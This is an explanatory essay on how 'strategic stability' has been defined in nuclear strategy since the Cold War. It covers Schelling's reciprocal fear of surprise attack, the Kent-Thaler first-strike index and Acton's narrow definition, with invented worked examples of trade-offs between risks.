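# Narrow and broad definitions of strategic stability since the Cold War

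## What strategic stability meant by the end of the Cold War

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy and arms control. In its oldest and narrowest sense, it means that neither of two nuclear-armed states feels pressure to launch its weapons first. American analysts worked out the idea during the 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were using the term in joint documents. Since then officials and scholars have applied it more widely, even to peaceful relations between states in general, and they have never settled on one definition. Some of them think the wider meanings fit the real causes of war better, while others think they have left the term with little analytic use. Anyone defining stability between states competing in artificial intelligence faces the same disagreement.

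All sides in the debate over strategic stability start from Cold War reasoning about deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that a state could avert war by keeping the ability to strike back in kind. William Borden, whose *There Will Be No Time* came out a few weeks later, instead expected a duel between air bases, won by the side that destroyed the other's bombers. Michael Gerson, who tells this history in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, finds in the two books the danger and the cure that occupied strategists for the next 45 years. Borden saw that a surprise attack might destroy a nuclear force on the ground, and Brodie that nobody gains from an attack if retaliation is certain.

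### From vulnerable bombers to the pressure to strike first

In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, led a study of bomber bases for the US Air Force. In a crisis the bombers were to fly from the United States to bases in Europe, refuel, load their bombs and go on to their targets. Preparing for war in this way would have made the force easier to destroy, because many overseas bases lay within reach of Soviet aircraft and the air force saved space by parking the bombers close together, near the fuel tanks and repair shops. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that the United States moved overseas.

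In 1953, according to Gerson, the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 120. This numerical superiority was little help in deterring an attack that could destroy American bombers on the runway. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. He brought this argument to a wide audience with *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958).

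Making the bombers safer would take years and a great deal of money. Until then, the United States had the cruder remedy of launching first if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack. President Eisenhower told his military advisers that prudence would require getting the bombers into the air at the first notice of hostile action. He also remarked that he could recall the bombers once they were in flight, but that they might never take off if they stayed on the ground.

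Strategists then supposed that Soviet leaders, with vulnerable forces of their own, would reason the same way. Set out as an argument, the result is this:

1. Each side could destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons by striking first.
2. Each side would therefore suffer less in a war that it started than in a war that the other side started.
3. Each side knows that this holds for the other as well.
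4. So each side has some reason to expect an attack, even if neither wants a war.
5. That expectation is itself a reason to strike first, and since each side knows that the other has this reason too, the expectation grows.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, focused on the growth in step 5. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who both understand their predicament could still become its victims. Each fears an attack a little, each then has to fear the other's fear, and the probability of war rises through what he called a "multiplier" effect. In a companion paper he wrote that "we have to worry about his striking us to keep us from striking him". On this account, two governments could end up in a nuclear war without hatred, ambition, a territorial claim or any other reason to fight.

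Wohlstetter compared the situation to a gun duel in a Western, in which the man who fires first survives and hesitating is the riskiest choice for either man. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised a similar worry in April 1958, when he protested against American flights of nuclear-armed bombers over the Arctic. He asked what would happen if Soviet bombers also took off whenever meteors or electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radar. The two air fleets would see each other over the ice, he warned, and each side would conclude that it had grounds for an all-out attack.

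Apart from Gromyko's protest, the Americans had very little evidence about how Soviet leaders thought. Analysts assumed that Moscow thought about the bomb exactly as Washington did, which Gerson describes as a sort of mirror-imaging. He finds this curious because the same analysts talked so much about Soviet aggression and ideology in the 1950s. He allows that the assumption may have been correct, but historians still lacked access to the relevant Soviet archives when he wrote. The field's founding argument was therefore a deduction about incentives, supported mainly by American behaviour.

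### Delicate and stable balances

The vocabulary came from elementary physics. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a push, while a marble on top of an upturned bowl is in unstable equilibrium because the slightest push makes it roll off. Schelling, in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, explains that in the title of Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror", "balance" meant equilibrium and "delicate" meant unstable. Two equal arsenals can form either kind of balance. A false alarm may be enough to start a war if each side can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, even though their forces are perfectly symmetrical, but it passes without war if neither side can.

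Survivable forces, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike, therefore remove the argument's first premise, the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side keeps enough missiles on hidden submarines to ruin the other after any attack. A leader who strikes first then suffers about as much as one who waits, so he gains nothing by acting early. Because the same is true of his adversary, he has less reason to expect an attack, and the spiral of fears does not develop.

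Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, considered what this would mean for a president in a crisis. With missiles at known sites, a leader who receives an ambiguous warning can wait and perhaps lose them, or launch and perhaps start a devastating war on false information. Missiles at sea would give him time to think. Burke had an interest in this conclusion, since the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money and had the Polaris missile submarine to offer. But his reasoning is sound regardless, and it matches what Wohlstetter and Brodie had concluded without a stake in the Navy's budget.

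Schelling concluded that arsenals should be safe while populations stayed exposed, which newcomers to the subject tend to find perverse. In his scheme, a "good" weapon can only hurt people and cannot damage the other side's striking force, while a "bad" weapon rewards whoever fires first. Strategists came to use "mutual vulnerability" for the condition in which each side can devastate the other no matter who strikes first. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, accepted the implication when he told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was developing invulnerable forces of its own. He reasoned that Soviet leaders could not possibly think of attacking the United States unless they believed their own weapons were at risk.

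Capable people had earlier taken the opposite view. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Eisenhower that a period was coming in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other regardless of who struck first. Later strategists regarded that condition as the hallmark of strategic stability in the narrow sense. Killian's panel called the period one of "instability", thought it full of danger, and urged the United States to delay it as long as possible and then escape from it.

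Schelling's view shaped American nuclear forces. The Air Force kept part of its bomber fleet in the air at all times. It abandoned the Atlas and Titan missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile might take to arrive, and bought the quick-launching Minuteman, which was kept in dispersed concrete silos. The same reasoning was an argument against missile defence. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would increase the advantage of striking first. Schelling recalls that McNamara persuaded the Soviets of this, and it became the basis of the 1972 treaty between the two countries restricting such defences.

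Strategic stability in this sense could also be greater with more missiles, contrary to ordinary intuitions about disarmament. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, considers a treaty limit on missile numbers and asks how many missiles would survive a first strike. In an invented example, 50 surviving missiles are enough for a devastating reply, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. Under a limit of 100 missiles a side, an attacker who fires all 100 leaves about 50, and a few more missiles hidden from inspectors would bring the survivors below 50. Under a limit of 400, the attacker would have to fire three missiles at every target, 1,200 in all, to leave only 50, so the higher limit is safer. Missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets (MIRVs) weaken this argument, because ten missiles with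 ten warheads each can attack a hundred missiles.

### First-strike, crisis and arms race stability

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, analysts used the single term "stability". Their successors distinguished three kinds, and later writers disagree about strategic stability partly because they have different kinds in mind.

First-strike stability is a condition in which the technical features of both sides' forces give neither a reason to strike first. It depends on factors such as the number and accuracy of warheads and how well each side has hidden or protected its own. Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND, whose definition Elbridge Colby quotes in his and Gerson's volume, include leaders' perceptions of these forces. In their definition, neither leader believes that the force posture puts the other under pressure to strike, and neither sees an advantage in striking to avoid something worse.

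Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, including pressure from misperception, stress and poor communication. Two states whose submarines are safe from attack could have first-strike stability but lack crisis stability, for instance if a faulty radar reports an attack and the line to the other capital is down. Technology cannot remove some of these pressures. Schelling observes in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and provoke a war. More money can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other.

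Not every writer separates first-strike stability from crisis stability. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, uses the term "first-strike stability" in his title but treats desperation and fatalism, as well as calculation, as possible sources of a first strike. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, cautions that "crisis instability" covers more than one type of incentive.

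Arms race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. (James Acton, a physicist and arms control scholar, would count only the incentives that come from fear of a first strike.) Arms race stability concerns budgets and factories over years, while crisis stability concerns decisions over hours or days, and the two can conflict. If both sides rush to put missiles on submarines, they are in an arms race, but first-strike stability improves. If a treaty freezes two small and vulnerable arsenals, the arms race stops, but each side still has a reason to strike first.

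### An index of first-strike stability

First-strike stability is the easiest of these to quantify, since its inputs are counts of weapons and estimates of damage. In October 1958, shortly before a conference with the Soviet Union on surprise attack, the American paper *Stability* used a mathematical model of missile attack and retaliation to judge proposals for inspection. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler then turned the method into a full RAND report, *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

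The index that goes with the method needs two estimates for each side. Let F be the cost that a side would bear if it struck first, mostly damage from the enemy's retaliation. Let W be the cost it would bear if it waited and the enemy struck first. The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

index = (F ÷ W for side A) × (F ÷ W for side B)

A side avoids a lot of damage by striking first if the ratio is low, and almost none if it is near 1. The figures below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the worst damage imaginable.

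| | Cost of striking first (F) | Cost of absorbing a first strike (W) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A, vulnerable forces | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Side B, vulnerable forces | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Side A, survivable forces | 78 | 80 | 0.975 |
| Side B, survivable forces | 97 | 100 | 0.97 |

With vulnerable forces, the index is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. With survivable forces, it is about 0.95, because a first strike no longer spares the attacker much retaliation. This raises the cost of striking first until it nearly equals the cost of waiting. A high score therefore reflects mutual vulnerability, and nobody is safer if war breaks out.

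A small calculation, separate from the index, connects these ratios to Schelling's reciprocal fear. Suppose that waiting brings no loss if no attack comes. A leader who puts the probability of an enemy attack at p then faces an expected loss of p × W if he waits and a loss of F if he strikes. Striking looks better once p exceeds F ÷ W, so the ratio is also the threshold for striking. In the vulnerable case, side B would strike once it thought an attack more than 50 per cent likely, and side A once it thought an attack more than 75 per cent likely. Suppose a radar fault then raises B's estimate to 55 per cent, past its threshold. If A learns of the fault and of B's reaction, A must raise its own estimate sharply, perhaps past 75 per cent, which would give A a reason to strike too. With survivable forces the thresholds are 97 per cent or more, and the same fault would not lead either side to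 strike.

The calculation also shows why Kent and colleagues thought first-strike stability a more demanding test than deterrence. In the vulnerable case, A would still suffer 60 points of damage if it struck first, which ought to deter any sane government in quiet times. But that prospect no longer deters A when it believes it will almost certainly suffer 80 points if it doesn't strike first.

Kent and colleagues applied the method to the real arsenals of 1988 and found no undue instability in either side's offensive forces. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the type of weapon and the way it was based mattered more than the total. Schelling had made the same point about missile limits, and their calculations now supported it.

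Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. In the invented example, if A's new defence intercepts much of a weakened retaliation but little of a full attack, A's cost of striking first might fall from 60 to 30 while its cost of waiting falls only from 80 to 75. The defence alone would then lower A's ratio to 0.4 and the index to 0.2. Kent and Thaler thought that a thin defence, enough against an accidental launch or a third country's missiles, might do no harm, but the first phase of the American plan then under discussion seemed to them to go beyond that level.

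The index has limitations that matter to the later argument. A score of 0.375 could also come from one side with a ratio of 1 and another with a ratio of 0.375, which is a more lopsided danger. Ratios don't reflect scale either, so a war that costs 5 or 10 scores the same as one that costs 50 or 100. Someone has to decide what counts as a cost and how much damage equals 80. The index also omits what the two states are quarrelling over, and whether they are quarrelling at all. People who hold the narrow view of stability consider that omission proper because they want to isolate what the weapons add to the risk of war.

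### What the superpowers meant in 1990, and what else the term could mean

The US-Soviet *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* declared in 1979 that stronger strategic stability was in both countries' interest. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), issued on 1 June, came close to a shared definition. It tied strategic stability to agreements that would improve the survivability of forces, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. In practice this meant putting fewer warheads on each missile and favouring weapons that could survive an attack, so the two governments used the term to mean little more than first-strike stability.

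The 1990 agreement obscured an older disagreement. When American and Soviet experts met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss surprise attack, the Americans wanted to discuss the technical aspects of weapons inspection. The Soviet side wanted to discuss the tensions that made an attack likely, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They argued that inspection would at best give warning of an attack, whereas the task was to remove the threat at its source. The conference ended after five weeks without agreement. The two sides thus held narrow and broad views of the problem before "strategic stability" was a standard phrase. After 1990, Russian officials again took a broad view, using the term for much more than first-strike incentives.

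Edward Warner, who represented the US secretary of defense in the New START arms control talks with Russia, has sorted modern uses of the term "strategic stability" into three levels. Acton takes up the scheme in his chapter for Colby and Gerson, which the Carnegie Endowment (2013) also published. At the narrowest level, the term means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. At its broadest, it means a regional or global environment in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

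Acton judges that American officials use the narrowest definition more consistently than others who regularly use the term, though even they sometimes depart from it. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text without defining them. The words mostly referred to incentives to strike first, but occasionally had a wider meaning.

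Whether two states have strategic stability can depend on which of Warner's levels is used. If two nuclear-armed states fought a conventional border war while neither had any reason to fire a nuclear missile first, they would have strategic stability at the narrowest level but not at the next. In 1990 Kent and Thaler judged first-strike stability between the superpowers to be "currently robust", yet by Warner's broadest meaning the United States and the Soviet Union had lacked strategic stability for more than forty years.

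## The narrow definition: no pressure to act from fear of a first strike

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, sets out Warner's three levels but proposes a definition narrower than any of them. In his definition, strategic stability concerns only what states do because they fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first. A state that builds missiles for prestige, or fires one to stop an invading army, may well be dangerous, but its behaviour is not a sign of strategic instability in this sense.

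Acton spends much of the chapter defending the concept of strategic stability against people who think it useless, but he writes that the lack of an agreed definition "seriously detracts from the quality of debate on nuclear policy". He worries that people argue at cross purposes. One analyst might call a missile defence destabilising because it weakens the other side's retaliation, while another calls it stabilising because it reassures allies. These claims don't contradict each other, because the analysts are using the term differently. Critics can also refute the loosest version of the concept and claim to have refuted the whole idea.

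Much of his American evidence comes from the 49 uses of "stable" and related words in the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. Most appear alongside policies such as putting only one warhead on each land-based missile. A missile with three warheads is a tempting target because an attacker might destroy all three with one or two warheads. The administration defended the change as "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first", which is stability in the narrow sense.

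Other passages in the review make sense only under a wider definition. The administration supported the treaty banning nuclear tests partly because it would encourage states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to formalise their voluntary halt to testing. Nuclear weapons would then matter less in those states' defence strategies, which the administration expected to strengthen strategic stability. The narrow definition does not explain this expectation, because a state can give its nuclear weapons a smaller role and still leave them open to attack. The review also credits nuclear weapons with "promoting stability globally and in key regions". In a 2011 television interview, Rose Gottemoeller, then an assistant secretary of state, said that she wanted "assured stability" with Russia in place of mutual deterrence. Under the narrow Cold War definition, mutual deterrence between survivable forces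 was already stability, so she must have meant something else by the word.

These examples show that officials used the word loosely, but not that anyone made a worse decision as a result. Acton's claim about the quality of debate rests more on his experience of the field than on evidence of worse decisions. He grants that definitions are to some extent arbitrary, and he chooses among them by conceptual clarity. A clear definition might bring people closer on policy, and if not, they could at least see why they disagreed.

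### One definition for crises and arms races

Acton builds his definition from two smaller ones. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. An arms race is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage in a crisis by using nuclear weapons first. In a book on disarmament two years earlier, Acton had counted any incentive to enlarge a nuclear force as arms race instability. By 2013 he had concluded that it was more helpful to limit the term to build-ups driven by fear of a first strike.

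Writers usually define strategic stability as crisis stability plus arms race stability. Acton objects that this makes the two look like different phenomena, when both are responses to the same fear and differ in how long the response takes. Under his joint definition, deterrence between two states is stable when neither "has or perceives an incentive to change its force posture" out of concern that the other might be the first to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

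"Force posture" here means the number and kinds of weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how ready they are to fire. Acton also includes their use. "Has or perceives" covers governments that are wrong about their own vulnerability. A government that mistakenly believes an enemy can find its submarines may act as dangerously as one whose submarines really are exposed. The clause about concern makes a state's motive part of the definition, and most of the arguments for and against Acton's version are about that clause.

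He lists what a frightened state could do and sorts the options by how long they take, to show that crises and arms races belong together. For example, a state might have 40 missiles at known sites, and its leaders might come to believe that a rival could destroy nearly all of them.

If the leaders have only minutes, hours or a few days, they can use the missiles before they lose them. This is the classic danger in Schelling's work. No state has ever launched missiles for this reason, so Acton relies here on war plans. US and Soviet plans included options for pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike.

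States can instead raise the alert level within hours or days. They generally keep a large part of their nuclear forces off alert, and in a crisis they can send submarines to sea, move mobile missiles out of their bases, or fit warheads normally stored apart from the missiles. These steps make the weapons harder to destroy, but the rival may see these steps as preparation for an attack, and scattering the weapons makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. The risk grows if leaders, afraid that an attack will kill them or cut their communications, authorise officers in the field to launch without further orders.

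Within months or a year or two, the state can move weapons it already has or deploy ones it has kept in reserve. Over several years, it can build more warheads and missiles or develop types that are harder to find. A rival may then read the build-up, rightly or wrongly, as preparation for aggression and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another feel less safe.

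Acton supports the three slower responses with historical cases, which are stronger evidence than war plans. His list also implies, though he does not dwell on it, that a build-up can both result from instability and reduce it. If the imaginary state spends five years moving its 40 missiles on to submarines, it then has little reason to fire early or scatter its forces in a hurry. Under the joint definition, the relationship is unstable as long as the state has reason to build the submarines, and becomes more stable once they are at sea. Anyone using the definition therefore has to look at how new weapons change each side's vulnerability, not only at how many there are.

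### What the motive clause leaves out

Warner's narrowest level counts incentives to use or build nuclear weapons whatever the motive, while Acton keeps only those that come from fear of the other side's first use. The difference matters in cases like these:

| What a state has an incentive to do | Warner's narrowest level | Acton's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire because it expects a nuclear attack within hours | Unstable | Unstable |
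| Fire to halt a conventional invasion that it is losing to | Unstable | Outside the definition |
| Add missiles because an enemy could destroy those it has | Unstable | Unstable |
| Add missiles for prestige, or to give its arms factories work | Unstable | Outside the definition |

The invasion case is the controversial one. Nuclear-armed states with weak conventional forces generally plan to use nuclear weapons if a stronger neighbour attacks them, even if the neighbour uses none. Acton agrees that governments should try to reduce every incentive for first use, but denies that it helps to put them all under one heading.

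Including the motive makes the definition harder to apply, because an observer can count missiles but must infer why a government built them. Acton himself says that the available information on China's nuclear build-up does not allow a definitive judgement on the balance between strategic and bureaucratic reasons. Governments also act from several motives at once. One way to apply the definition to such cases is to ask what the state would have done without the fear. If it would have built 300 missiles in any case, and fear led it to build 500, then the extra 200 are the sign of instability, but nobody can observe how many it would have built without fear. Warner's narrowest level is easier to apply because a build-up counts whatever the reason for it, but it puts build-ups driven by vanity in the same category as those driven by fear.

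### Where Acton goes beyond the Cold War idea

Acton's definition is narrow about motives but quite broad about everything else. He thinks Cold War writers took too limited a view of what might frighten a state and what a frightened state might do.

They worried mostly about a large first strike meant to destroy the enemy's arsenal and so limit the damage from retaliation. Few states could attempt one. Acton wrote in 2013 that, in a conflict with the United States, only Russia had anything close to the necessary forces. A state that feared for its weapons might instead fire one or two of them to scare its opponent into backing down. He thinks this is much more likely than an all-out strike, and he counts it as crisis instability because it is also driven by fear of a first strike. A weak state can therefore cause crisis instability even if it has no hope of disarming its enemy.

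The Cold War literature also concentrated on first-strike stability, in part because analysts could put numbers on silos and missiles but not on emotion or bad advice. Since these affect the same decision, Acton calls first-strike stability a necessary but not a sufficient condition for crisis stability. (One of his footnotes sits awkwardly with this. He says there that crisis stability does not guarantee first-strike stability, because a state might attack out of the blue in peacetime. But if first-strike stability were strictly necessary for crisis stability, then crisis stability would guarantee it. He probably means that vulnerable forces make any crisis that does occur less stable.)

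Acton uses the same distinction to defend the concept against critics of models such as Kent and Thaler's index. The models cover only some of the possible causes of nuclear war, as their developers sometimes acknowledged. Acton considers much of the criticism reasonable but does not accept that it discredits the concept they are meant to measure. Rejecting stability because of the models, he says, would be like rejecting nuclear deterrence out of distaste for game theory. The comparison seems fair, though it leaves him with a concept that is harder to apply, because nobody has a method for assessing bad advice comparable to the one Kent and Thaler used to calculate a score from their estimates.

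Acton also extends the definition to cover threats from non-nuclear weapons. When strategists first took up the problem, a state could plausibly stop an enemy's nuclear weapons only by hitting them first with its own. Some governments now fear that the United States could destroy many of their missiles with accurate conventional weapons, such as cruise missiles or rocket-launched gliders, and then intercept the few that survived and were launched. Acton includes these fears whether or not they are technically sound, because a mistaken fear can still create pressure in a crisis. He also includes attacks on a state's ability to operate its nuclear forces, such as attacks on the communications that carry launch orders.

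### Fear of attack as one route to war among several

Many critics think any definition of this sort misses what matters. By 1988 they included Wohlstetter, whose work on vulnerable bombers had done much to start the discussion. He and Stephen Prowse rejected the concept. They thought it assumed that states attack mainly because they mistakenly believe the other side might attack. Looking back on the Cold War in 2011, David Yost found the concept "alluring and elegant" but wrong about how governments decide to go to war, since it treated the features of nuclear forces as decisive. Frank Harvey argued in 2003 that trade was a better guide than military competition to relations between the United States and Russia, and that large-scale conflict between major powers was becoming less likely.

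Acton accepts almost all of this. He says that the main causes of conflict are political, cultural, economic, historical or ideological, and that conventional forces probably do more than nuclear ones to restrain states from day to day. But he replies that defenders of strategic stability never claimed otherwise. Schelling wrote that arms were neither the only determinant of international conflict nor a neutral element in it. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly observed in 1991 that arms controllers had never expected crisis instability to cause a war without a political conflict. Acton argues only that if relations become so bad, for whatever reason, that nuclear use is a realistic possibility, it would be much better if nobody felt pressed to use a weapon for fear that someone else was about to.

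Some invented figures illustrate the claim. Suppose that two states have a 20 per cent chance of a severe crisis in the next decade, and that in such a crisis there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them uses nuclear weapons from fear of the other's first strike. The chance of nuclear use by this route is 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent. Better political relations might halve the chance of a crisis, and safer submarines and a reliable hotline might halve the chance of use once a crisis has begun. Either change would reduce the overall chance to 0.5 per cent. Acton's definition of strategic stability concerns the chance of such use during a crisis, while most of his critics are discussing the chance that a crisis occurs.

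On these figures, the narrow concept can still be useful even if the critics are right about what causes crises. Their case would be stronger if the chance of a crisis were close to zero, because what happened in one would then hardly matter. Harvey held roughly this view in 2003, but it has become less plausible. More than two decades later, Acton's *Optimal Deterrence* described a generally rising risk that the United States would fight a conventional war with China over Taiwan, or with Russia over American allies, particularly the Baltic states.

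But the two numbers are not fully independent. Acton himself says that a build-up that begins in fear can worsen relations, and so raise the chance of a crisis as well as change what happens in one. Bad relations also make an ambiguous radar signal look more like an attack. A defender of a broad definition could reasonably say that these interactions are the real subject and that the narrow definition covers only part of each. Acton would presumably answer that one has to name the parts before studying how they interact.

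His argument also supports only having a term for pressure that comes from fear of a first strike, and that term need not be "strategic stability". Acton partly concedes this in his conclusion, where he regrets that the concept did not get a "less grandiose name" and suggests "deterrence stability". He thinks "strategic stability" wrongly suggests a theory of whether states can have stable relations. He therefore wants people to treat the concept as just one test of a nuclear policy, alongside its effectiveness as a deterrent, its cost, its bureaucratic feasibility, and its effects on domestic politics and alliances. But a reader who sees the phrase in a government document will not see that qualification. By 2013 the Obama administration had given strategic stability a larger role than Acton recommends, making it the centrepiece of its nuclear relations with Russia and China.

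### Different risks, different remedies

Acton separately argues against a slightly broader definition, which would cover first use of nuclear weapons for any reason, because he thinks it would group together problems with different solutions. If a state might fire because it fears a nuclear attack, one can make its forces harder to destroy, protect its command systems, improve its early warning and give it a dependable line to the other capital. These measures do little to stop a state from firing because it is losing a conventional war. Useful measures in that case include reducing the imbalance in conventional forces, through a build-up or arms control, and finding non-nuclear responses to chemical and biological weapons. A strong state could also give up policies, such as regime change, that drive weak ones to seek nuclear weapons. Acton admits that better political relations would help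 with both problems, but he thinks the practical steps that adversaries might agree on are mostly different for each.

A measure that reduces one of these risks may also increase the other. Acton cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who considered in 2009 how a weaker state's leader might act when losing a war with the United States. Afraid of losing power, he might use a nuclear weapon as a last resort to make Washington stop. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should be able to destroy all or nearly all of his nuclear weapons, to deter him from using them. They recognised that he might respond by preparing to fire at the first sign of attack, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. Supporters of damage limitation reasoned similarly during the Cold War. They accepted what they thought was a small increase in the risk of Soviet pre-emption because they expected a larger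 reduction in the risk of a Soviet conventional attack in Europe, which might have forced the United States to use nuclear weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows what a broad definition could conceal. Under policy A, the United States leaves an adversary's missiles alone. Under policy B, it acquires the means to destroy most of them. The figures are the chances that the adversary uses nuclear weapons first during a war, assuming that each case of first use has only one motive.

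| | First use from fear of a nuclear attack | First use to coerce, for other reasons | Any first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Policy B | 3% | 1% | 4% |

An analyst who defines stability as the absence of any incentive for first use would report that B is the more stable policy, because it carries a 4 per cent risk of first use rather than 5 per cent. An analyst who follows Acton would report that B is worse for strategic stability, because it triples the risk of use from fear, but that it is much better at deterring coercive use. Both reports are accurate, but only the second shows that the government is accepting a higher risk of use from fear in exchange for a lower risk of coercive use.

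A government that wants to avoid nuclear use should choose B, which has the lower total risk, provided that the figures are right and all first use is equally bad. The people killed by a nuclear weapon are no better off if the leader who fired it was trying to coerce someone rather than acting from fear. Calling the narrow measure "stability" could lead a government to prefer A merely because it scores better on that measure, which would be a mistake.

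Neither condition can be relied on in practice, because the figures would be estimates and the people making them would disagree. If B's risk of use from fear is 5 per cent instead of 3, its total rises to 6 per cent and A is the better policy. If that risk is 4 per cent, the two policies tie. So the choice depends on one uncertain figure, and people who discuss only the total cannot tell that they should be debating that figure.

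The severity of use matters as well. Suppose that use from fear does twice the damage of coercive use, perhaps because it is more likely to involve many weapons at once. Counting it double gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 7, which makes A preferable. The ranking reverses once use from fear is more than one and a half times as bad as coercive use. Acton expects most use from fear to be limited, so the true ratio may not be that high, but considering the question at all requires separating the two kinds of use.

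Knowing the parts also helps in finding a third policy. If the United States keeps A but strengthens its allies' conventional defences, it might reduce the adversary's chance of coercive use from 4 per cent to 2, bringing the total to 3, which is lower than under either original policy. An analyst with only the totals of 5 and 4 could not tell that most of the danger remaining under A came from conventional war.

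All of this favours reporting the risks separately. It gives less support to Acton's definition, because someone could define strategic stability as the absence of any incentive for first use and still publish the whole table. Acton argues that a catch-all term "tends to obscure" why strategists disagree. That may well be true of how people usually write about nuclear policy, but careful writers could avoid the problem under either definition.

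Acton's extension of the concept to limited use also makes the columns harder to keep apart. For example, American aircraft might be destroying an adversary's army and have begun to hit bases where the adversary keeps nuclear missiles. If the adversary's leader then fires one missile at an empty stretch of sea as a warning, he may be afraid of losing his arsenal, the war, or both. By Acton's definition, the case is crisis instability to the extent that the leader fears a nuclear first strike. An observer, and perhaps the leader himself, would find that extent hard to judge.

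The argument about trade-offs can also be made against Acton's joint definition. Suppose a state builds 200 accurate missiles so that enough of its force will survive an attack. It now has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but its rival has more reason to fear for its own missiles and starts building too. Judging whether strategic stability has improved again requires separating crisis stability from arms race stability. Acton can answer that the two kinds of instability share a cause and often a remedy, unlike the incentives behind coercive use and use from fear. Submarines whose missiles are too inaccurate to hit silos make one side safer without threatening the other side's land-based missiles, so they reduce the pressure both to fire early and to build more weapons. That answer works for such submarines, but for the 200 accurate missiles, the joint definition hides a trade-off much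 as the catch-all does.

Acton used his distinction in March 2013, at a Carnegie Endowment debate on Colby and Gerson's volume. Colby wanted the United States to make a less powerful version of the W76, a warhead for its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Acton argued that the new warhead might make deterrence marginally more effective but could significantly harm strategic stability, and he cited this as an example of why the two need separate names. Colby replied that Russia and China would be unlikely to see the warhead as a first-strike weapon.

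The exchange supports Acton in one respect, because it reduced a general quarrel about nuclear policy to a factual question about how Moscow and Beijing would interpret a particular warhead. But Colby answered that question while holding a different definition of strategic stability. The two men did not need to agree on the term as long as both understood which effect Acton was talking about.

### The narrow definition since 2013

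In the summary of his chapter for a RAND volume, Acton (2014, *The Enduring Relevance of the Cold War*) called strategic stability the most frequently maligned part of the Cold War's intellectual inheritance. He wrote that its defenders generally oppose attempts to make Russian and, more recently, Chinese nuclear forces less survivable, because such attempts might lead to arms racing or to pre-emptive attacks in a crisis, the two ends of the timescale he described in 2013.

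By 2025 Acton was using the same reasoning but relying little on the label. *Optimal Deterrence* argues against counterforce targeting, the practice of aiming nuclear weapons at an enemy's nuclear weapons. Acton argues that if China or Russia believed its forces were in danger during a war, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. It might also issue nuclear threats, disperse its missiles or give subordinates the authority to launch them. Over time, both countries would probably build more weapons, and the United States would then need still more to target them. He discusses these dangers under the headings of escalation and arms racing, and considers the effect on deterrence separately, as he had recommended in 2013.

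He has since become willing to judge the trade-off. In 2013 he declined to say whether frightening an adversary about its nuclear forces deters it, and argued only that serious people thought so. In 2025 he concluded that the benefit is too small to justify the risk. The United States would struggle to find mobile missiles that can hide in tunnels and under bridges. Russia can launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive, and China is close to being able to. Both countries can build more weapons than the United States can destroy. In the invented table's terms, he now believes that policy B would not bring coercive use down from 4 per cent to 1.

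Acton still presents some choices as trade-offs. The United States could make China and Russia less fearful by keeping surveillance aircraft away from the areas where their mobile missiles patrol, by not trailing their missile submarines, and by not attacking command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Each restraint would make it harder to win a conventional war. He leaves that judgment to planners with access to classified information.

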